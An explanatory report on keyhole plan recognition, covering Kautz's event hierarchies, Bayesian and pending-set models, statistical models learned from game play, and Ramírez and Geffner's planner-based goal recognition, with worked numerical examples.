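# Inferring an Agent's Goals from Limited Observations: Keyhole Plan Recognition and Team Monitoring by Overhearing

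## What is keyhole plan recognition?

Plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal and plan from its observed actions. The agent and the observer may each be a person, a robot or a piece of software. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on the problem since the 1970s. Much of the early work concerned stories and conversations. Other uses include software that offers its users help, assistance for operators in industrial control rooms, and the tracking of intruders in computer networks. In keyhole plan recognition, the agent does nothing to help the observer, who must rely on whatever actions happen to be visible, as if watching through a keyhole.

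### The parts of the problem

Suppose a woman sees through a kitchen window that her neighbour is filling a pot with water and lighting the stove. She will probably conclude that he is making pasta. He might instead be boiling eggs or sterilising jars for jam.

Each thing the neighbour does is an action. His goal is the condition he wants to bring about, such as having a plate of cooked pasta. Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, define a plan as a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the situation the earlier ones produced, and the goal holds at the end. Filling the pot, lighting the stove, adding the pasta and draining it is a plan in this sense, but the same actions with the draining first are not, because there would be no pasta to drain.

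The woman at the window has an observation sequence, the ordered record of what she has noticed: pot filled, stove lit. She also knows something about what people do in kitchens. If that knowledge is a list of the plans an agent might follow, usually with their steps and the order of the steps, it is a plan library. "He is making pasta" is a hypothesis, one possible account of which plan he is following. Freedman and Zilberstein write the problem as a triple $(KB, O, H)$ of a knowledge base, an observation sequence and a set of hypotheses. Solving it means using $KB$ to match $O$ to a member of $H$. The knowledge base contains only what the observer knows or assumes, so it may be wrong about the neighbour.

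Plan libraries are usually arranged as trees, called plan hierarchies. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, give an example from an imaginary space station. An operator who wants more available power can either generate more or use less. To use less, she opens access panel 2 and then shuts off two experiment subsystems in either order. Some branches of the tree are therefore alternatives, of which the agent picks one, and others are steps, all of which it must carry out.

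### Activity, goal and plan

*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), identifies at least three problems that researchers have called plan recognition. The problems differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Problem | Input | Output | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor readings over time | A label for each stretch of readings | Video frames become "fills pot" |
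| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of discrete symbols, such as named actions | A goal, perhaps with a probability | "Fills pot, lights stove" becomes "wants pasta" |
| Plan recognition | The same kind of sequence | The plan's structure: steps done, steps still to come and, traditionally, the goal | "Making pasta; water heating; pasta not yet in" |

The main difficulty in activity recognition is noise, whereas in goal recognition it is that the same evidence supports several conflicting hypotheses. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) points out that the two can be chained, with activity recognition supplying the named actions from which goal recognition starts.

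How much of this an observer needs to infer depends on what she will use it for. The woman only needs to know her neighbour's goal to tell whether he will be eating soon, but to hand him a colander at the right moment, she also needs to know his plan and how far along he is.

A fourth term, "intent recognition", has no settled meaning. Freedman and Zilberstein use it for working out why an agent is doing something, and mostly mean goal recognition by it. Mirsky and colleagues advise against the term because philosophers, soldiers and the general public each mean something different by it. This report uses "goal" instead.

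Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson gave an early statement of the problem in *The plan recognition problem* (1978). Given a sequence of actions by one actor, the task was to infer the actor's goal and also, in the wording that Mirsky and colleagues quote, to "organize the action sequence in terms of a plan structure", which shows which actions serve which subgoals. Schmidt and colleagues' system, BELIEVER, was a psychological theory of how human observers understand what other people do, and it dealt only with single actors. Mirsky and colleagues still list recognizing a plan carried out by a team among the field's open challenges.

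### Agents that help, ignore or hinder the observer

The word "keyhole" comes from research on dialogue. Later writers credit the distinction between keyhole and intended recognition to a 1981 paper by Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. The book version, *Beyond question answering* (1982), starts from the fact that people who question a computer system expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. For example, a traveller who asks a clerk when the next train to the coast leaves expects the clerk to realise that she wants to catch it, and to tell her if the platform has changed.

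In intended recognition, the agent acts or speaks so that the observer will understand its plan. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches ordinary behaviour. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, notes that the observer of a cooperative agent can also assume that the agent has arranged its actions to make its intentions clear. This gives the observer good reason to accept the obvious interpretation. In keyhole recognition the agent has made no such effort, so the observer needs other evidence for that interpretation.

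Definitions of keyhole recognition vary. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls recognition keyhole if the observed agent does not know about it and intended if it does. Mirsky and colleagues call it keyhole if the agent is either unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) requires that the observer not affect the agent at all, and gives the example of a drone that monitors ground targets from high altitude.

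These definitions differ on a neighbour who knows that people can see into his kitchen but cooks as he always does. Under the awareness test he belongs with the traveller at the ticket window, which seems wrong because he isn't trying to make himself understood. The inference depends on whether the observer's presence changes the agent's behaviour. The rest of this report therefore uses "keyhole recognition" to mean recognising the plans of an agent that neither helps nor hinders the observer, whether or not it knows it is being observed.

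An agent may also try to hinder recognition. A burglar who walks up to a house with a clipboard and a hi-vis jacket has chosen his actions so that a watcher will infer the wrong plan. Mirsky and colleagues call this adversarial recognition, and it needs its own methods, which a later section covers. Most of the literature deals with the keyhole case. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of methods at the time assumed an agent unaware of its observer, and *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* still leaves both helpful and hostile agents to future work. "Keyhole" describes an assumption the observer makes, and the observations alone may not reveal whether it holds, because a competent deceiver looks the same as an agent that is hiding nothing.

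### What the observer misses

An observation sequence rarely includes every action. Freedman and Zilberstein note that actions can be missing because the observer blinks, the sensors cannot register a certain kind of action, or a written record keeps only the key events.

Missing the end of the sequence differs from missing actions in the middle. Lesh and Etzioni (1995), who built a program that infers a computer user's goal from the commands she types, assume that the program has a record of every action so far and none after. Anyone who wants to predict or assist is naturally in this situation, since a correct guess about dinner is of little use once the neighbour has eaten. If the observer has seen every action so far, it can also discard any hypothesis in which an unseen action made a seen one possible.

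Noise can also add an action to the record that the agent never performed, or confuse one action with another. Sometimes the observer sees no actions and has only messages. From a radio call of "we've reached the bridge," the observer can identify one point in a plan but must infer the steps before and after it. A later section covers inference from such messages, which is called overhearing.

Observations can also be more detailed than the plan they belong to. In an example of Kautz's, the observer knows of a plan to get food by buying it at a supermarket, and learns that the agent is walking to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan includes going to a supermarket but doesn't specify which one or how to get there. An observer who required a hypothesis to account for every detail would have to reject the correct hypothesis.

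### Why one observation fits several plans

Observed actions are ambiguous mainly because different plans share steps. Kautz uses a library of four plans: going hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting and robbing a bank both include getting a gun, so an observer who sees the agent get a gun cannot deduce either plan from that action alone. Even to conclude that the agent is doing one or the other, the observer must assume that the library is complete, so that nobody gets a gun for a reason it leaves out.

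Now the agent goes to the bank. Robbery would explain both actions, but so would a hunting trip with a stop on the way to cash a cheque. Unless there is reason to think otherwise, Kautz prefers the hypothesis with the fewest separate plans, which here is robbery. This rule doesn't settle an example from Goldman and colleagues, in which a space station operator opens access panel 1 and starts generator B. Both actions belong to the plan for generating more power and also to the plan for generating more oxygen, so each hypothesis needs only one plan.

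Even an efficient agent's early actions can fit more than one goal. Freedman and Zilberstein call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins optimal plans for two different goals. The length of the longest such sequence is the environment's worst-case distinctiveness, the most actions an agent can take on an optimal plan without revealing its goal. In the kitchen, if the optimal plans for pasta and eggs share only their first two actions, using the pot and the stove, that length is two.

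Further observations help mainly by ruling out goals. Lesh and Etzioni follow a user of the Unix operating system who first moves to a directory called "papers". She is evidently not looking for a free printer or reading her mail, because neither requires a change of directory. She then lists the files. Perhaps she wants to know how much memory they take up. A better command exists for that, but people don't always use the best command, so this goal remains possible. Next she searches the file paper.tex for the word "motivating". That rules out the memory goal. It also rules out the goal of finding a file named paper.tex, because the search doesn't help with that. She may well be looking for a file that contains the word.

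Every elimination in this example depends on the assumption that the user types no irrelevant commands. Lesh and Etzioni explain that they need this assumption because, if an agent could take arbitrarily many irrelevant actions, any observed action might be unrelated to its goal, and the observer could never rule out a goal. But the assumption also means that a user who opens the wrong directory by mistake can cause the observer to discard her real goal.

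### Bayes' rule for goals

Elimination treats all the survivors alike. Hunting and bank robbery both remain after the agent gets a gun, yet in most places hunters far outnumber bank robbers. Kautz concedes the point: a major strength of probabilistic methods over his own is that they can represent some plans as likelier than others from the start. The tool for this is Bayes' rule. For a goal $G$ and an observation sequence $O$,

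$$P(G \mid O) \propto P(O \mid G)\,P(G).$$

The left side is the probability of the goal given the observations, which the observer wants to find. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

The prior, $P(G)$, is the probability that the agent has this goal, as judged before the observer has seen it do anything. It depends on the agent's habits and circumstances. In Goldman and colleagues' space station example, a planned spacewalk makes it more likely that the operator will want more power, while a drop in the oxygen level makes oxygen the better explanation for why the operator opened the same panel.

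$P(O \mid G)$, the likelihood, asks how probable these observations would be if the agent did have the goal. It demands more of the observer than it seems to. If the goal affects the observations only through the plan $\pi$ that the agent chooses, the term breaks down into

$$P(O \mid G) = \sum_{\pi} P(O \mid \pi)\,P(\pi \mid G).$$

So the observer has to know how an agent with this goal chooses among the plans that would achieve it, and how her own incomplete and sometimes mistaken view of events determines what she records when the agent carries out a plan.

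Invented numbers can illustrate the rule. Suppose the neighbour's priors are 0.6 for pasta, 0.3 for eggs and 0.1 for sterilising jars, and the woman sees him fill his largest pot to the brim. He would do this with probability 0.5 for pasta, 0.1 for eggs and 0.9 for jars. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.30, 0.03 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives about 71% for pasta, 7% for eggs and 21% for jars. If a crate of ripe plums on the counter changed the priors to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the same action would give about 77% for jars and 21% for pasta.

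The observer can also use the likelihood to learn from what does not happen. In the earlier example, the operator has opened panel 1 and started generator B, and power and oxygen are equally likely goals. The oxygen plan has one more step, starting the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues point out that as other actions go by without that step, the observer should grow steadily more confident in the power hypothesis. They assume for simplicity that an agent picks at random among the actions open to it. Suppose the operator also has an unrelated chore with one step available at a time. If she wants oxygen, she chooses each time between the chore and the oxygen generator, and picks the chore half the time. If she wants power, only the chore is left. Three chore steps in a row therefore have a likelihood of 1/8 under the oxygen goal and 1 under the power goal, which raises the probability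 of the power goal from 50% to 89%. This works only if the observer would have noticed the oxygen generator starting. If its sensors often miss that event, not detecting it is much weaker evidence.

Dividing by the sum requires two further assumptions, which Kautz identifies in Bayesian methods generally. The hypotheses must cover every possibility, and no two of them can be true at once. A neighbour who boils eggs while he waits for the pasta violates the second assumption, and the observer can fix this by adding "pasta and eggs" to her list. A neighbour who is heating water to dye a shirt violates the first, but the observer can't tell this from the total, because the probabilities of pasta, eggs and jars will still add up to one.

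## How does an observer infer a plan from a list of known plans?

*Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986), by Henry Kautz and James Allen, also assumes that the observer's list of hypotheses is complete, though its theory contains no probabilities. Kautz and Allen defined plan recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. Their observer uses ordinary deduction from the observations, the plan library and some explicit assumptions about the library. In 1999, Goldman and colleagues credited the article with framing the discussion ever since. Much of the later work, including theirs, is an attempt to repair its weak points.

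### The event hierarchy

In the longer version of the theory, Kautz uses the word "event" for both plans and actions. His plan library is an event hierarchy, which records the kinds of each event and the parts that make it up. For example, making spaghetti is a way of making noodles, and making a pasta dish includes making noodles, making a sauce and boiling the noodles. An event that is not part of anything larger, such as preparing a meal or washing the dishes, is an End event. Recognising a plan means describing the End events that produced the observed ones.

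The hierarchy can also include constraints. In Kautz's cooking example, the same cook must make the noodles and the dish, the noodles she boils must be the ones she made, and she must boil them after making them.

His library of hunters and bank robbers is small enough to write out in full:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hunt}(x) &\rightarrow \text{GetGun}(s_1(x)) \wedge \text{GoToWoods}(s_2(x))\\
\text{RobBank}(x) &\rightarrow \text{GetGun}(s_1(x)) \wedge \text{GoToBank}(s_2(x))\\
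\text{CashCheque}(x) &\rightarrow \text{GoToBank}(s_1(x))\\
\text{GoHiking}(x) &\rightarrow \text{GoToWoods}(s_1(x))
\end{aligned}$$

The top line means that if $x$ is a hunting trip, then $x$ has a step $s_1(x)$, which is getting a gun, and a step $s_2(x)$, which is going to the woods. The labels $s_1$ and $s_2$ name the steps but do not order them. Four more rules, left out here, classify each of these plans as an End event.

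### From an action to the plans that contain it

These rules state which actions each plan involves, but the observer needs to infer the plan from the actions. With these rules alone, seeing the agent get a gun does not even imply that he has a plan. She could add a rule that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank commits a robbery. But then she could conclude nothing until she had seen both steps, and the usual reason for recognising a plan is to predict its remaining steps. The new rule would also wrongly identify a hunter as a robber if he got his gun and stopped at a bank to cash a cheque.

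Kautz instead spells out what it means for the library to be complete. He uses three kinds of assumption, which a program can generate from the library before the agent acts, and a fourth kind that depends on the observations.

| Assumption | What it lets the observer conclude | In Kautz's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustiveness | An event of a general kind belongs to one of the listed special kinds | Every sauce is marinara, Alfredo or pesto |
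| Disjointness | An event does not belong to two kinds unless the library lists something that is both | A pasta dish is not a meat dish |
| Component/use | An action is either an End event or a step in one of the listed plans that include it | Anyone boiling something is making a pasta dish |
| Minimum cardinality | There are no more End events than the observations require | The noodles and the marinara sauce are for one dish |

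The component/use assumption does most of the work. For the gun it is

$$\text{GetGun}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,[\text{Hunt}(y) \wedge x = s_1(y)] \;\vee\; \exists y\,[\text{RobBank}(y) \wedge x = s_1(y)],$$

so that whoever gets a gun does so as a step in a hunting trip or a step in a robbery. Kautz compares this to a way of reasoning about change. If an object has a new colour, and painting and burning are the only known ways to change a colour, then someone painted it or burned it.

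His longer cooking example shows how the assumptions combine. The observer knows in advance that the cook will not make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream, and then sees the cook making some kind of noodles.

1. Only pasta dishes include noodles, so the cook is making a pasta dish. The observer can already predict that the cook will boil the noodles.
2. The library lists three pasta dishes: spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto and fettuccine Alfredo. Without Alfredo sauce, two remain.
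3. Both of them use spaghetti, so the noodles are spaghetti, although the observer never saw their shape.
4. The cook starts on a marinara sauce, which belongs to spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. If there is only one End event, it must be the dish on both lists, spaghetti marinara.

As steps 1 and 3 show, an observer who cannot tell which plan the agent is following can still infer whatever all the simplest candidate plans have in common, and that may be enough to act on.

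The observer's conclusions can be wrong if the library is incomplete. If someone adds meat ravioli to the hierarchy, the assumption that no pasta dish is a meat dish becomes false, and an observer with the old library would have reasoned correctly to a wrong answer. Kautz accepts this limitation and restricts the theory to stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list in advance all the ways of achieving a goal, because an observer who built new plans from the preconditions and effects of actions would have infinitely many to consider. Other researchers have since found ways to infer plans without such a list.

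### The fewest plans that fit

To apply the last assumption in the table, the observer first supposes that there are no End events, then at most one, then at most two, and so on. She stops at the smallest number that is consistent with the observations, the library and the other assumptions.

In the example of the gun and the bank, the observer stops at one End event, the robbery. If she knows from some other source that the agent is not robbing the bank, one End event is no longer enough, so she considers two and concludes that he is hunting and cashing a cheque.

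A further observation can also overturn the conclusion. Suppose the agent gets the gun, goes to the bank and then goes to the woods. No plan in the library includes both the bank and the woods, so the observer has to assume he is following two plans, and three pairs fit: hunting and cashing a cheque, robbing the bank and hiking, or robbing the bank and hunting with the same gun. She can now conclude only that he got the gun to hunt, to rob a bank or both, which she already knew before he went to the bank.

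### What the search costs

Finding the smallest set of plans can take a very long time. If each plan is treated as a set of steps, the task is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every observed action. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A library of 30 plans has more than a billion possible combinations. The search is much easier if the agent can follow only a few plans at once, since 30 plans make only 435 pairs.

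To find the right number of End events, the observer has to check whether each assumption is consistent with everything else she believes. Kautz states his full theory in first-order logic, where no program can do this correctly in every case. The algorithms in his chapter instead keep a separate record of what follows from each assumption about the number of plans, and drop a record when they find a contradiction in it. They run much faster than a general theorem prover, but they can miss conclusions that the theory would justify.

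In *Getting Serious About Parsing Plans* (1990), Marc Vilain looked for easier cases of plan recognition by treating a sequence of actions as a sentence and the plan library as a grammar. A hunting trip is then a phrase made of the words "get gun" and "go to woods". This makes recognition faster when the grammar is context-free, meaning that each rule expands one symbol into a string of others. For a fixed grammar of this kind, standard parsers take time at most proportional to the cube of the number of actions. The resulting parse tree is also a plan hierarchy, which shows which action served which plan.

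However, the words of a phrase in such a grammar stand next to each other in a fixed order, and the steps of a plan often don't. If the plans in Kautz's library had a fixed order of steps, the parser could misread an agent who gets a gun, goes to the bank and then goes to the woods. Even if the agent only cashed a cheque on the way to a hunting trip, the parser could not combine the gun and the woods into a hunting plan, because the bank visit comes between them. The only parse left would be that the agent robbed the bank and then went for a hike.

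Steps that can happen in any order are hard for a grammar to handle, even within a single plan. Goldman and colleagues give the example of the space station operator, who can shut off two experiments in either order once she has opened the panel. A grammar can list both orders, but ten unordered steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. According to Goldman and colleagues, Vilain used parsing to study how hard Kautz and Allen's problem was and did not offer it as a working method. Michael Wellman and David Pynadath later proposed a parser that assigned probabilities to its parses, but Goldman and colleagues object that it had the same trouble with interleaved plans.

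Matching actions to a plan library is also hard for methods that don't use grammars. According to *Intention Recognition for Partial-Order Plans*, it is hard because plans can be interleaved, there are many possible plans, and some actions fit more than one plan.

### When the simplest explanation is improbable

The fewest-plans rule does not account for how rare robberies are, so it may lead the observer to the wrong plan however fast the search is.

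Suppose that on a given day, the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of robbing a bank, a 1 in 100 chance of going hunting and a 1 in 20 chance of cashing a cheque. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the goals are independent and that either explanation would make the gun and the bank equally likely. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{hunt})\,P(\text{cheque})}{P(\text{rob})} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.00001} = 50.$$

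The two innocent goals together are 50 times as probable as the robbery, so the fewest-plans rule picks an explanation with a probability of about 2%.

Counting plans is a reasonable substitute for calculating probabilities when all the plans in a library are about equally common. If every plan had a prior probability of 1 in 100, a single plan would be 100 times as probable as a particular pair of independent ones. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued for Bayesian inference in 1993 on the grounds that it favours the smaller explanation when the plans are equally likely and can also choose between explanations of the same size.

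The assumption of equal likelihoods is doubtful, because details of the scene can easily make it false. If a robber always carries the gun up to the counter, and a hunter with a cheque to cash brings a gun to the counter only once in 200 visits, then seeing a gun there favours robbery by 200 to 1. This outweighs the priors, making the final odds 4 to 1 in favour of robbery.

### Bayesian networks for plans

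With more than a handful of goals and actions, an observer needs a systematic way to do these calculations. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) gives rules for building a Bayesian network from a knowledge base of facts about the world, written in first-order logic. A program then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans.

In a Bayesian network, each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether the agent is hunting, and an arrow runs from each node to the nodes that depend directly on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the gun and bank example, arrows would run from "hunt" and "rob" to "gets gun", and from "rob" and "cheque" to "goes to bank".

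Suppose for simplicity that each step happens exactly when the agent has a plan that includes it. With the priors above, the probability of robbery changes as follows:

- When the observer sees the agent get a gun, it rises from 0.001% to 0.1%.
- When he goes to the bank, it rises to 2%.
- If she then learns that he is indeed going hunting, it falls to 0.02%.

Statisticians call the last change "explaining away". The hunting trip accounts for the gun, so the gun is no longer evidence of robbery. The observer learned nothing new about the bank, but her beliefs about his visit there also changed, because the network connects the visit to the gun through the robbery.

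Many readers will still feel that a man who gets a gun and goes to a bank is going to rob it. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 1989), suggests why. It considers how the presence of an object affects what people infer about plans, and reports that a single parameter of the researchers' network seemed to determine whether its responses suited a story or real life. The paper attributes the difference to authors choosing what to mention, which makes facts in a story usually relevant. Robbery is therefore a sensible guess when a story mentions a gun. No author chooses what a keyhole observer sees, so she should give more weight to how common hunters are.

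Goldman and colleagues later criticised this approach, noting that Goldman and Charniak had defined their probabilities over the tree of plans, which made it awkward to include facts about the world that affect which goals an agent adopts. The networks also could not represent an action that has not happened yet. They could only leave open whether it had happened, or state that it never would.

### A model of the agent at work

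The 1999 model starts from how an agent carries out plans. At any moment there are certain actions that the agent could take next, and Goldman and colleagues call these the pending set. The agent behaves as follows:

1. It adopts a set of goals, possibly several at once, and chooses a method for each.
2. Every action with no unfinished steps before it goes into the pending set.
3. The agent picks one action from the set and carries it out.
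4. That action leaves the set, and any actions it has made possible enter. The agent returns to step 3 until nothing is left.

To recognise a plan, the observer runs this process in reverse. Let $h$ be a combination of goals and methods, and let $S_t(h)$ be the pending set under $h$ after $t$ actions. If the agent picks at random from the set, then

$$P(h \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(h)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_{t-1}(h)|}$$

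as long as every observed action $a_t$ was pending when it happened. If any was not, $h$ has probability zero.

#### Steps the agent could have taken but didn't

The size of the pending set makes inaction evidence, as it did when the space station operator kept doing chores and never started the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues' example replaces the chores with a third goal, raising the temperature. Each goal has a prior probability of one half, and the operator may have any combination of them. After opening panel 1 and starting generator B, she checks the temperature and raises the thermostat, the two steps for heating.

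If she wants power and heat, each of those last two actions was the only one pending, so each had probability 1. If she wants oxygen and heat, starting the oxygen generator was also pending both times, so each action had probability ½. The two combinations were equally probable when generator B started, so power and heat is now four times as probable as oxygen and heat.

Goldman and colleagues' program adds up all the combinations and gets these results:

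| What the operator has done | Wants more power | Wants more oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Opened panel 1, started generator B | 64% | 64% |
| Then checked the temperature | 74% | 48% |
| Then raised the thermostat | 83% | 31% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because she may want both. The probability for oxygen falls well below its prior of 50% even though she has done two of the three steps towards it.

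How quickly the observer loses confidence in oxygen depends on how the agent is assumed to choose among pending actions. Goldman and colleagues suggest that an action might become more likely the longer it has been pending. An observer who assumed this would lose confidence faster. But if operators normally leave the oxygen generator until last, the missing step is only weak evidence against oxygen, and an observer who assumes they pick at random will lose too much confidence.

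#### Several goals at once

The pending set can hold steps from different plans, so interleaving needs no special treatment. Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. Only the heating plan includes a temperature check, so she certainly wants more heat. Because she opened panel 1, she must also want power, oxygen or both, and the model gives power and oxygen a probability of 66% each. It also gives a 47% chance that she will start generator B next and a 47% chance that she will raise the thermostat. The remaining 5% or so is the chance that she has a third goal and will start on it by its other method.

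A parser would have had trouble here because neither plan is finished before the other begins. The model also lets one action serve two plans, so an operator who wants both power and oxygen opens panel 1 only once.

Sometimes an action serves no larger plan. Control room operators often check a reading when they have nothing else to do, and a model that treats every temperature check as a step towards heating would assign a probability of 1 to a goal the operator doesn't have. Goldman and colleagues therefore let the designer give any action some probability of happening for its own sake. How strongly a temperature check indicates heating then depends on how common idle checks are compared with attempts to raise the temperature.

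A planned spacewalk raises the prior probability that the operator wants more power, and it also changes the model's predictions of her actions. Suppose she wants more power exactly when someone is preparing a spacewalk, and the chance of that is one half. News of a spacewalk then raises the probability that she will begin by opening panel 2, the first step in using less power, from 15% to 29%.

#### Observers that also act

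Goldman and colleagues wanted to build systems that assist operators, and such a system changes the sequence of actions it is trying to interpret. In their example, plan $p$ is action $a$ followed by $b$ and then $c$, and plan $q$ is $a$ followed by $d$. After the agent does $a$, each plan has a probability of two thirds, since the agent may be following both. If the agent then does $b$, the observer can be certain that the agent is following $p$, and the probability of $q$ drops to one third because $p$ already explains $a$.

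Now suppose the assistant does $b$ on the agent's behalf. The action is no longer evidence of what the agent wants, so both probabilities should stay at two thirds. But $b$ still makes $c$ possible, so $c$ enters the pending set if the agent is following $p$. An assistant that didn't separate its own actions from the agent's would become more confident in its guess each time it acted on that guess.

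#### What the model leaves out

Goldman and colleagues offer the model as a definition of the problem and do not claim that their program solves it efficiently. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of goals. A goal with two methods can be absent, pursued one way, or pursued the other, so the space station example has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, but 20 such goals would have about 3.5 billion. The model also does not represent the world in which the agent acts. An action makes later steps of a plan possible, but it cannot fail, and it cannot change the conditions that led the agent to adopt a goal.

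### Learning the probabilities from real players

For the space station, the designers wrote the plan library and assumed the probabilities. Human behaviour is often too complicated for designers to do this. Zukerman and Albrecht write in *Predictive Statistical Models for User Modeling* that interest in statistical models of computer users arose from the limits of traditional ways of representing knowledge about those users.

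In *Bayesian Models for Keyhole Plan Recognition in an Adventure Game*, Albrecht, Zukerman and Nicholson (1998) tested dynamic belief networks on people playing a Multi-User Dungeon, an adventure game that many players share. Dynamic belief networks are Bayesian networks that repeat the same variables at each point in time. The game had thousands of possible actions and locations. The networks predicted a player's current goal, next action and next location from what the player had done so far.

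The networks learned their probabilities from records of play. In a simple network of this kind, where each observation depends only on the goal and the observation before it, the update is

$$P(G \mid o_1,\dots,o_t) \propto P(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, G)\,P(G \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1}).$$

The program estimates $P(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, G)$ by counting moves in the training records, so nobody has to write down why players make them. Suppose that players looking for treasure went from the harbour to the lighthouse on 30 out of 40 occasions, and players hunting a dragon did so on 3 out of 60. When a new player goes from the harbour to the lighthouse, the program multiplies the odds of treasure over the dragon by 0.75/0.05, or 15.

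Counting is difficult because most combinations never come up. Two thousand actions and two thousand locations make four million pairs, and each pair needs a separate count for every goal. A network that represents every connection between actions, locations and goals will have too little data for most of its entries, while a simpler one will omit connections that matter. Albrecht and colleagues therefore built several networks that represented the relations in the game to different extents, and compared how well they predicted. They reported high predictive accuracy, even though the records were incomplete, sparse and noisy. They then used abstraction and simple learning techniques to make the most promising networks faster without significantly changing how accurately they predicted goals.

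This is good evidence that an observer can learn to infer goals from ordinary behaviour without a hand-written library of steps. But the networks predicted a player's goal and next move without reconstructing the plan that connects them. An observer would need more structure to tell how far a player has got through a plan, or which actions belonged to which of two interleaved plans.

The probabilities an observer learns also depend on whose behaviour it learns from. In *Training Goal Recognition Online from Low-Level Inputs in an Action-Adventure Game*, Gold studied players with three possible goals: exploring, fighting and returning to town. His model, a variant of the hidden Markov model, treats the goal as a hidden state that can change during play and infers it from the player's visible actions. To train it, he told players which goal to pursue and counted their actions.

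For first-time players, a model trained on the player's own actions appeared to do no better than one trained on the experimenter's. Models trained on the same players' later attempts did significantly better than models trained on their first attempts. Beginners may still be learning how the game works, so their early actions may reveal little about how they will pursue the same goals once they know it.

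## How can goals be inferred without a list of known plans?

A plan library contains only behaviour that somebody has listed or recorded. If roadworks close the neighbour's usual road to the supermarket and he takes a route he has never driven before, a library of his past routes will not contain it. An observer with a map can still guess where he is going, because she can find the new route herself. Kautz had ruled out this approach because there would be infinitely many plans to consider. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, avoided that problem by considering only the optimal plans for each goal, which existing programs could find.

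### Replacing the library with a planner

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It uses a model that lists each available action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before it), effects (the facts it makes true or false) and cost. If every action has a cost of 1, the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest actions. The observer needs this model, the starting situation and a set of candidate goals.

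Ramírez and Geffner kept a goal only if at least one of its optimal plans contained all the observed actions in the order they were observed. Other actions could come in between, so the observer did not need a complete record. In one of their examples, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. An optimal plan for each word takes 14 actions. The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Only TRAY can still be spelled in 14 actions if the plan has to include those three, so the observer keeps TRAY and discards the other two.

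An observer who already has a plan library can use a planner too. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate libraries into action models. An action model also handles combined goals better than a library does. If the neighbour wants both pasta and eggs but owns one pot, he has to decide which to boil first or whether to boil them together, so he can't simply add the egg plan to the pasta plan. A planner can work this out from the action model, whereas a library would need a separate entry for the combination.

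### From costs to probabilities

The 2009 rule, which keeps only the goals with a perfectly efficient plan, is too strict for most real agents. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) describes an agent that crosses a grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not the shortest route to any of them, so the rule eliminates all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches.

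The 2010 method gives every goal a probability instead. For each goal $G$, a planner computes two costs:

- $c_{\text{with}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that includes all the observed actions in order.
- $c_{\text{without}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not. It may include some of the observed actions, but not the whole sequence.

An ordinary planner does not accept observations as input, so the observer builds them into the planning problem. She gives each observed action a marker, a new fact that becomes true when the agent performs the action, provided the previous marker is already true. She can then restrict the planner to plans that include the whole sequence by adding the last marker to the goal, or to all other plans by requiring that marker to be false.

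The likelihood of the observations is then

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-b\,(c_{\text{without}} - c_{\text{with}})\bigr)},$$

where $b$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer cheaper plans. The formula follows from assuming that $P(O \mid G)$ is proportional to $\exp(-b\,c_{\text{with}})$, that the probability of not seeing $O$ is proportional to $\exp(-b\,c_{\text{without}})$, and that the two add up to one.

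Here is an example with $b = 1$ and equal priors:

| Goal | Cost with the observed actions | Cost without them | Likelihood | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 98% |
| B | 14 | 10 | 0.02 | 2% |

An agent that wanted A would have had to spend 2 more to avoid the observed actions, while an agent that wanted B spent 4 more than it needed to by taking them.

These percentages depend heavily on $b$. With $b = 0.1$, the same costs give A 58%, and as $b$ approaches zero, both likelihoods approach one half and the observations stop making any difference. The right value also depends on the unit of cost, so an observer who switches from kilometres to metres has to divide $b$ by 1,000 to get the same answer. Ramírez and Geffner require only that $b$ be positive, so the observer has to choose it from what she knows about the agent.

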